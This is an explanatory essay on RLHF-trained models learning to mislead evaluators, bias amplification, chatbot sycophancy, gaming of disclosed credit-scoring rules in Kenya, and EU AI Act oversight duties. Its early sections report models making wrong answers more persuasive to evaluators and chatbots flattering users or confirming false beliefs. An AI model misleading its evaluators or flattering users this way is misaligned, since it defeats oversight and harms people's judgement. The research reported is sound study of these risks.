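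When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but the details of the training later turned out to matter a great deal.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model did not receive the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. When the critics repeated the training, the question-answering model gave the same letter, A or B, about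 98% of the time.

They then ran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues' replication covered only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long to fit. They found the cuts there less severe and were less sure that the cuts explained the result.

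*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argued that cutting long texts is common in training and that withholding the passage imitates the conditions of real evaluators, who don't have time to check a long article. Their reply defends the experiment as a model of poor supervision, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention these limits.

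The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to catch them, though not how often ordinary training does so. The two sets of results suggest that the danger depends on how well the scoring system can recognise a right answer. Being right is a good way for a model to get a high score if the scorer can recognise right answers, but if neither the model nor the scorer has the necessary information, the model can only raise its score by being more persuasive.

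Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they point out that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish this feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer. A user who asks ChatGPT whether they were right to quit their job has a stake in the answer and often can't check it.

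### Explanations that survive because people like them

When developers train a model on people's approval, they also select which explanations it gives, because people rate the whole reply. Weller warned that a deployer can choose the most persuasive of several faithful explanations. Training can make a similar selection without anyone reading the explanations, and it doesn't require them to be faithful. Explanations meant to inform users can then end up serving the company by improving its ratings.

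The effect on users may be worse than a general increase in persuasion. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Wen and colleagues' training made such contradictions rarer in arguments for wrong answers. If the same thing happens in deployed chatbots, the explanations will look better, but people will lose one of the few clues that help them reject wrong answers.

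*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines a related problem in the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. Training on preferences can favour reasoning that scores well over reasoning that reliably reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper addresses this by giving the reward model additional information about what influenced the answer. Ordinary users don't have this information when they rate a reply.

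Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs from the internal activity of the model they had trained, but the method did little better than guessing. The same method had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour.

### A small bias that grew on its way back to people

A model that learns from people can also change the judgement of people who later use it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from one group of people to a model and then to a second group.

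They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On new sets of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The same kind of network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when they trained it on the correct answers.

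The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were noisy (only 63% were correct). Suppose the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that answers "sad" 53% of the time at random will match about 50% of the labels, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%, so training favours the second. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this small bias, it answered "sad" every time. It did not exaggerate a bias of the same size when the labels were otherwise accurate.

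Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so their own judgement had shifted.

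Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. People who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate. The people who then saw this second group's answers did not become more biased. To find out whether this was because the answers were less biased or because they came from people, the researchers also switched the labels.

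| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the first and last blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% and 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% and 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% and 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No reliable change |

Both the network's answers and the label on them influenced people. Truthfully telling people that the answers came from an AI made the network more influential. When it disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was a person. Those told it was an AI had also heard that it "was trained to perform the task", which may have sounded like a recommendation.

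A second experiment tested whether people notice such an influence. Participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate, a biased and an erratic algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so people can also learn good judgement from a system. The biased one raised their estimates by about 2 points. When these effects were compared on a common scale, the two algorithms had equal influence, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a system has affected them.

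The researchers also tested images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

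Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the second group's judgements, so they observed only one cycle of the feedback loop. They also did not test how long the shift lasted. Their face task was unusually likely to produce amplification, because half a second is too short for most people to judge 12 faces accurately.

### How users rate flattering and directive assistants

ChatGPT flattered people about their own lives, where there is often no correct answer for them to learn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

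In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their behaviour. Those it validated rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this experiment and two others with imagined conflicts, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering chatbot again.

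These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people less certain and more willing to apologise, in addition to any effect of praise. Either way, a company that trained on such ratings would reward the replies that left people more certain and less willing to apologise.

In an experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues tested whether disclosure reduces the influence of flattery by attributing identical replies to either an AI or a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its flattery changed their judgements just as much. Glickman and Sharot had found that the AI label increased influence, perhaps because their participants were judging many faces quickly, which seems more like a job for a machine than settling a quarrel, the task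 in Cheng's study.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to find conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others it wrote romantic messages for users to send and told them when to send them. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

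In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. The comparison can't show that people preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different ones, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

Ratings were lower than average when there were signs that someone had already acted against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. But when people had adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, ratings were still above average, and most of these people expressed no regret.

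### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when user trials looked good. It had not announced this update in advance, and its release notes had said too little, so it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The tests address the problem most directly, because they don't depend on users disliking flattery.

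Developers also rely less on raw ratings than the method's name suggests. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the risky behaviour. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest made little difference to how common the behaviour was. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would lead us to expect, but the reward model did not reliably discourage the behaviour either.

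OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, such as a suggestion to send a particular message. It will help less with false beliefs, because someone who never discovers the mistake may stay satisfied for years.

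## Phone users in Kenya who were told the scoring rule

When developers train a chatbot on users' approval, a measure of good answers becomes a target. A score can also become a target when the people being scored know how to raise it. The clinicians, allocators and judges in the earlier experiments learned about a tool they were using. A loan applicant who learns the lender's rule is being scored by it, and wants a high score whether or not it is accurate.

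In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how much accuracy a rule loses when the people it scores know how it works. They modelled their experiment on digital credit, a type of loan that 27% of Kenyan adults had outstanding at the time. A lender's app records how applicants use their phones, and a model calculates a credit score from the records.

### An app that paid people for seeming rich

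Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid rewards instead. The 1,557 participants were smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 measures of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they charged the battery.

In some weeks participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. Payments for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

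In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use suggested they had a high income. Other offers rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers randomly chose who would see only the offer and who would also see the scoring rule. People shown the rule read, for example, how much they would lose for every ten texts and gain for every ten calls, and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn.

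The researchers knew what each person should have received from a survey participants answered when they joined. For income, someone at or above the 90th percentile was due the full 1,000 shillings, and someone with half the 90th-percentile income was due 500. The rule's error was the difference between the amount due and the amount it paid.

### The response to a known rule

The researchers' model of gaming starts from a simple trade-off. Suppose a score adds β points for each unit of some behaviour. A person's natural level of the behaviour is x₀, and moving it to x costs them ½c(x − x₀)², so each further step away from normal costs more than the last. Leaving out the part of the score they can't affect, they choose x to maximise

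βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The benefit of one more unit is β and its cost is c(x − x₀). The person stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = x₀ + β/c

The behaviour shifts by β/c, so the score rises by β × β/c, or β²/c. With a weight of β = 2, if text messages are easy to change (c = 1), the person sends 2 more and gains 4 points. If calls are hard to change (c = 10), the person makes 0.2 more and gains 0.4 points. Doubling the weight would quadruple both gains.

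In Kenya, the estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. The higher cost of receiving calls makes sense because someone else has to make them. The standard rule for income added 0.625 shillings for each call a person made and subtracted 0.395 for each text they sent. According to the formula, a typical person who knew this rule would make about 1.3 more calls and send about 11 fewer texts a week.

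People who saw the rule made 13.7 more calls on average and sent 17.5 fewer texts. Those who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, which would have lowered their payments. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from chance, but the pattern was similar across all the offers. People who saw the rule moved in the rewarded direction for about 75% of the behaviours it counted, compared with about 39% for people who did not. Keeping the rule secret may therefore lead people to make an effort that doesn't benefit them.

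### A rule that allows for gaming

Gaming makes a score less accurate when some people can game more easily than others, because the score then partly measures skill at gaming. If everyone gained 4 points, the developer could correct the error by subtracting 4 from every score. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

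A developer can allow for this. Suppose a lender wants to predict something that rises by 2 points for each unit of natural behaviour, and natural behaviour has a variance of 1. Suppose also that c is 1 for half of the applicants and 4 for the other half. If the lender gives the behaviour a weight of 2, gaming adds 4 points to the first group's scores and 1 point to the second's. After the lender subtracts the average gain of 2.5, the first group's scores are 1.5 points too high and the second group's are 1.5 points too low, so the average squared error is 2.25.

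If the lender cuts the weight to 4/3, gaming adds 1.78 points for the first group and 0.44 for the second. After the subtraction, scores are only 0.67 points too high or too low, which adds 0.44 to the average squared error. The smaller weight also understates the real differences between people, which adds another 0.44. The total is 0.89, less than half the error before the cut, and no other weight gives a lower one.

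Björkegren and colleagues call such a rule "strategy-robust". It minimises error on the behaviour people are likely to show once they know the rule, whereas a standard rule minimises error on the behaviour in the training data. For income, the robust rule cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings and gave no weight to texts received. It barely changed the weight on calls, and it added a small deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

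Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed that no known algorithm can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule in general, but they gave an efficient method for cases where the difficulty of gaming a rule takes certain mathematical forms. The Kenyan model uses one of these forms. To use such a method, a developer needs to know how difficult gaming is, and Björkegren and colleagues spent much of their experiment measuring this.

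The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. One suggested calling a friend and leaving the line open all day. Their predictions of how hard each behaviour was to fake had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses predicted income much better than the standard rule, and predicted intelligence about equally well. A developer may not need exact measurements, as long as the rule avoids the behaviours that are easiest to fake.

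### What disclosure cost in accuracy

The table gives the typical error across all the offers.

| What participants faced | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, whatever their phone use | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, with the rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rule (standard error 4.2 points), but this figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the secret standard rule. It is therefore the increase an organisation would see if it switched rules and published the new one at the same time. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping that rule secret.

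The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2026. Its online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports the same prediction errors and adds a check that excludes people whom the app had earlier paid for a behaviour used in the rule. Among the remaining people, the disclosed robust rule still had a lower error than the disclosed standard rule ($4.11 against $4.68). But the secret standard rule had the highest error, $5.12, so disclosure appeared to reduce error rather than raise it. That last estimate is imprecise (standard error $0.45), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that robust rules withstand disclosure better is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure raises error by any particular amount.

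The choice of offers probably made the loss from disclosing the rule look larger than it would be elsewhere. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed, and they acknowledge in the appendix that these tend to be more sensitive to gaming. Some rules predicted how much people texted or used their phones, which are among the easiest things to fake. On the income offer alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have arisen by chance.

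The rules were also not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even without gaming, paying everybody the same amount would have been only about 1% less accurate than using the income rule. When a rule predicts so little, slight gaming can make it worse than having no rule. A credit score based on years of repayments would start with more useful information, which applicants would find harder to change.

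The model also overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A lender using such a model to decide whether to publish its existing rule would have expected several times the damage that disclosure actually caused.

### Retraining as a defence

Companies commonly keep their rules secret and retrain them when they stop working. Björkegren and colleagues showed how this can fail in a simulation with three behaviours. The standard rule put most of its weight on the most informative behaviour, which was also the easiest to fake. Its average squared error was 0.25 on the training data but about 4,200 in use. The retrained rule dropped that behaviour, so people stopped faking it. The behaviour then became informative again, and the next retraining restored it. After a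 thousand rounds the rule was still switching back and forth. The robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

The researchers chose the numbers in that simulation to make gaming severe. When they simulated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya, the retrained rule did almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than if nobody had retrained it.

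The lender with two groups of applicants shows when retraining settles. If the current weight is β, people's gaming adds variation of β²v to their behaviour, where v is the variance of 1/c between people (about 0.14 in the example). A standard method that trains on this behaviour will choose a new weight of

2 / (1 + β²v)

Retraining moves the weight from 2 to 1.28, then 1.63, then 1.46, and it settles at about 1.51. The average squared error is then 0.97, much lower than the original 2.25 but slightly higher than the robust rule's 0.89. If gaming is ten times easier for everyone, v is about 14, and the weight eventually alternates between 0.04 and 1.96. In this example, the weight settles only if v is below 1, so retraining works when people differ little in how far they can shift their behaviour.

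Retraining doesn't find the best weight, even when it settles, because each round treats people's latest behaviour as fixed. If the lender started with the robust weight of 1.33 and retrained, the weight would rise to 1.6. A higher weight looks better because the data don't reflect how much more people would game the formula if the lender adopted that weight.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the wider problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes what it was meant to predict. Gaming can cause this, but it can also happen without anyone trying to influence the prediction. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. As in the example, the paper's general conditions for retraining to settle require that the data not respond too strongly to a change in the rule.

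Predictions can also settle and be perfectly accurate while everyone is worse off. In Weller's road network, every trip lengthened from 83 to 92 minutes when drivers learned of an extra link. A navigation app that kept updating its forecasts would end up correctly predicting 92 minutes on every route, and a driver who switched from one of the original roads to the link would take 103. The problem is congestion, not gaming, so a robust forecast wouldn't help. Solving it would require a toll or closing the link.

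### Rules that leak

Keeping the rule secret also works only if people can't work it out. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A lender that relies on secrecy may not notice a problem until it suffers losses like these.

Secrecy probably protects accuracy less in practice than the Kenyan experiment suggests. Participants had weeks to guess the rules, while a real lender's customers have years and can compare notes. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, mentions a web search that suggested more than 50,000 sites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". If secrecy does protect accuracy less, publishing the rules would also reduce accuracy by less than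 the experiment suggests. On the other hand, participants who saw a rule also had little time to find the best ways to game it.

A leaked scoring rule benefits the people who hear about it. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, according to research by Camacho and Conover cited in the 2020 version. Manipulation then reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of families hiding possessions and of people borrowing and lending children. Knowing the formula gave the officials an advantage over poor families who had no contacts and didn't know what counted.

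A partial leak can also reduce accuracy more than publishing the rule. Suppose the lender in the example keeps its weight at 2, but the rule leaks to the half of applicants who can game it easily. Their scores rise by 4 points and nobody else's change, so after the usual adjustment every score is 2 points too high or too low. The average squared error is 4, compared with 2.25 when everybody knows the rule. A leak to one applicant in twenty raises the error only to 0.76, but gives those applicants an advantage of 4 points.

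The Colombian case doesn't show that publishing the formula would have been better, because officials who can enter false answers may do so whether or not the public knows it. But families who know the formula can at least check their own score and tell when a neighbour's makes no sense. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so some organisations can't rely on complete secrecy.

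### When a higher score is deserved

These calculations all assume that changing the behaviour doesn't change what the score is meant to predict. That is plainly true of the Kenyan income rule, since making more calls doesn't make anyone richer. But an exam may lead students to study and learn the subject, as the 2020 version points out, and students who raise their scores that way deserve them.

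The formula for gaming can cover both cases. Suppose each extra unit of behaviour truly adds m points to the outcome. A person who shifts by β/c gains β²/c points on the score and mβ/c points in reality, so the score overstates the improvement by

(β − m) × β/c

With β = 2 and c = 1, the score rises by 4. If m is 0, as with the phone calls, all 4 points are false. If m is 0.5, 1 point is real and 3 are false. If m is 2, the score is as accurate as before and the outcome has improved by 4 points. Publishing the rule is then beneficial in itself, and the easier it is to change, the larger the benefit. A robust rule designed as if all change were gaming would put too little weight on studying and discourage it.

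The same measure can reward both real improvement and manipulation. A student can raise a test score by learning algebra or by memorising last year's answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite evidence that people have manipulated scores on New York's high school exams. To find out how much of a change is real, a developer has to observe the outcome after people have responded to the rule. A lender can do this for the loans it grants by checking whether applicants with newly improved scores repay as often as earlier applicants with the same scores. It can't do this for applicants it turns away. Courts face the same problem, known as selective labels, with defendants they detain.

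Developers can also leave out any behaviour that seems easy to fake, but nearly every behaviour takes some effort to change, so the difference is one of degree. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, restricting the standard rule to the behaviours that were hardest to change made it less vulnerable to gaming, but sometimes also less accurate, because it lost useful information. The robust rule could instead keep an easily changed behaviour and give it a small weight.

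Gaming can even help a lender identify the borrowers it wants, if they are also the people who find it easiest to change their behaviour. For example, a borrower who makes the effort to learn the rule might also make more effort to repay. Nobody tested this with real loans, and the opposite is just as easy to imagine, since the swindler with 30 SIM cards also put in a lot of effort.

### Disclosures with and without a gaming cost

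Whether people game a disclosed rule depends mainly on what they can do with the information. The Kenyan rules were an extreme case because participants learned the exact weights on behaviours they could change within a minute, and could earn money by changing them.

The secret offers were also a partial disclosure, since they told people that an app was scoring them, and for what, but not how. The standard rule's error was $3.78 in those weeks, about 3% higher than the $3.66 when nothing depended on people's behaviour. Some increase is normal when a rule is applied to new data, so the gaming that resulted from telling people a system was in use may have raised the error by less than 3%. People also can't use an overall error rate to work out which behaviour to change.

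Publishing exact weights does little harm when people can't change the inputs. Most of Kentucky's points came from a defendant's record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and that record is fixed by the time of the arrest. A defendant might give a false address, but court officers had to verify it. A defendant who knows before an arrest that missing court adds points has a reason to turn up, which is what the court wants. Patients can't alter their bone density before a chest X-ray, so a hospital can publish what its model responds to without helping them game it.

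The same formula can be safe to disclose in one use and risky in another. The people who estimated New York apartment prices gained nothing from a higher price, so showing them the weights created no risk of gaming. If a mortgage lender valued homes with that formula, a seller could divide one bathroom into two and add $350,000 to the valuation.

Some disclosures about an organisation's own actions do not help the people it scores to game the system. For example, ICE decided to stop its tool from recommending release. Migrants could not have used that fact to alter their scores, so fear of gaming would have been a poor reason to keep it secret.

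Explanations of individual decisions are harder to classify. A lender that tells an applicant "you missed two payments" gives them a reason to pay on time, while "you send too many texts" gives them a reason to text less for a month. Applicants who compare explanations like the second can also work out much of the scoring rule. The lender could withhold that explanation, but then the applicant couldn't point out that a relative had borrowed the phone and sent the texts.

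## The European Union's duty of human oversight

In the European Union, someone refused a loan by a fully automated system has a legal right to ask how it used their data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Organisations that use such a system must appoint people to oversee it, and its developer must supply the information those people need to catch its mistakes.

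The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people for credit among its examples of high-risk uses. The high-risk category also includes AI that keeps a regulated product safe, as in robot-assisted surgery. The X-ray models in the hospital experiments would probably count as medical devices, which are regulated products, and so be high-risk too, while most conversations with chatbots are not.

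### From instructions to a stop button

The Act calls the developer of a system the "provider" and any organisation that uses the system in its work the "deployer". When a bank buys a credit score, the score's maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The provider has to write instructions for the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must include, such as the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. The provider must report accuracy for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". A black-box model can therefore comply, as long as the bank can interpret its output and use it properly.

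The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

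For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the bank's own duties. The bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

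Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score credit, must assess how a system will affect people's rights before first using it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. The assessment doesn't have to include evidence that the oversight works.

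The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A scoring system that its developer retrains once a year on loan officers' decisions might not count.

Finally, the European Commission's *Article 86* page describes the affected person's right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's consumer organisations, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

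### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July to simplify the Act, postponed them. The delay covers the rules that define high-risk systems and set out what providers and deployers must do about them.

| Rule | Applies from |
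|---|---|
| Data protection rules on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Support for staff to learn about AI (Article 4) | February 2025, weakened in 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or that AI generated certain content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but practical effect unclear |
| Instructions, oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 13, 14 and 26) for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
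| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the article that sets out which AI systems are high-risk, but they did not postpone Article 86, which covers only those systems. In its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the postponement, Austria's Sozialministerium told consumers they would have the Article 86 right from 2 August 2026. It is now uncertain whether anyone can rely on that right before December 2027.

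A system already on the market when the new dates arrive is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, and its provider can go on selling new copies. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore buy an old CV-sorting program in 2029 and have none of these oversight duties. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

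The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

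Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will still be too demanding when they take effect on the new dates. Lawmakers did permanently relax one requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

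### When a human's involvement counts

Until the postponed duties begin, people depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

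The word "solely" gives companies an obvious loophole, since they can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies automated results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

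The EU Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

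The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision. The lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would not have owed an explanation. But the judges didn't say how often a lender must depart from a score before the decision becomes its own. Suppose a loan officer reverses 2 of 1,000 recommended refusals. The override rate doesn't show whether the officer accepted the rest without reviewing them or studied each one and found that the score was nearly always right.

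In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. Telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

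If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment was about trade secrets, but this arrangement also suits cases where wide disclosure would lead people to game the system and make it less accurate, as happened in Kenya.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on a distinction that fits this ruling: transparency is nominal if people receive information they can't understand or use, and effective if they can. Most rejected borrowers would get only nominal transparency from the apartment formula, whereas "you would have qualified with €200 more income a month" shows them which figure to check.

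A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by putting a person meaningfully in charge of the decision. But doing so doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them.

According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law provides no equivalent. But it still covers decisions that a person made with help from a score, which is how most of the decision aids in the earlier experiments were used. An applicant who asks what role the score played could learn whether anyone considered anything else.

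### Does an informed overseer catch mistakes?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that people who understand a system and know about automation bias will reject its bad outputs. The earlier experiments give little support for this. Clinicians who saw a biased model's explanations still did much worse than clinicians with no model, and most of the bail judges who knew how the risk scores worked made poor decisions when they overrode them.

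In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested two measures that later appeared in the Act. Participants worked alone or in pairs to monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some received training about automation bias. The training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss a problem that the aid failed to report. Pairs made both kinds of mistake as often as individuals.

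These results suggest that awareness helps with some errors, although a short simulation can't show how long the effect lasts. Awareness is also unlikely to help a doctor find an adenoma that the software hasn't marked. The result for pairs is weaker evidence against the Act, because the participants worked together, whereas the Act requires two people to check a face match separately. Separate checks catch more errors if the checkers make different mistakes. If each checker independently misses 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both, but the second check catches nothing extra if the same lookalikes fool both people.

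A European experiment came closer to the uses the Act covers. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

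Discrimination is hard to see in a single recommendation, because a particular woman might have a weaker application than a particular man. It is easier to see across many cases, as with the X-ray model's use of bone density. The provider or a regulator could look for it by running the same applications through the system with the applicants' sexes switched.

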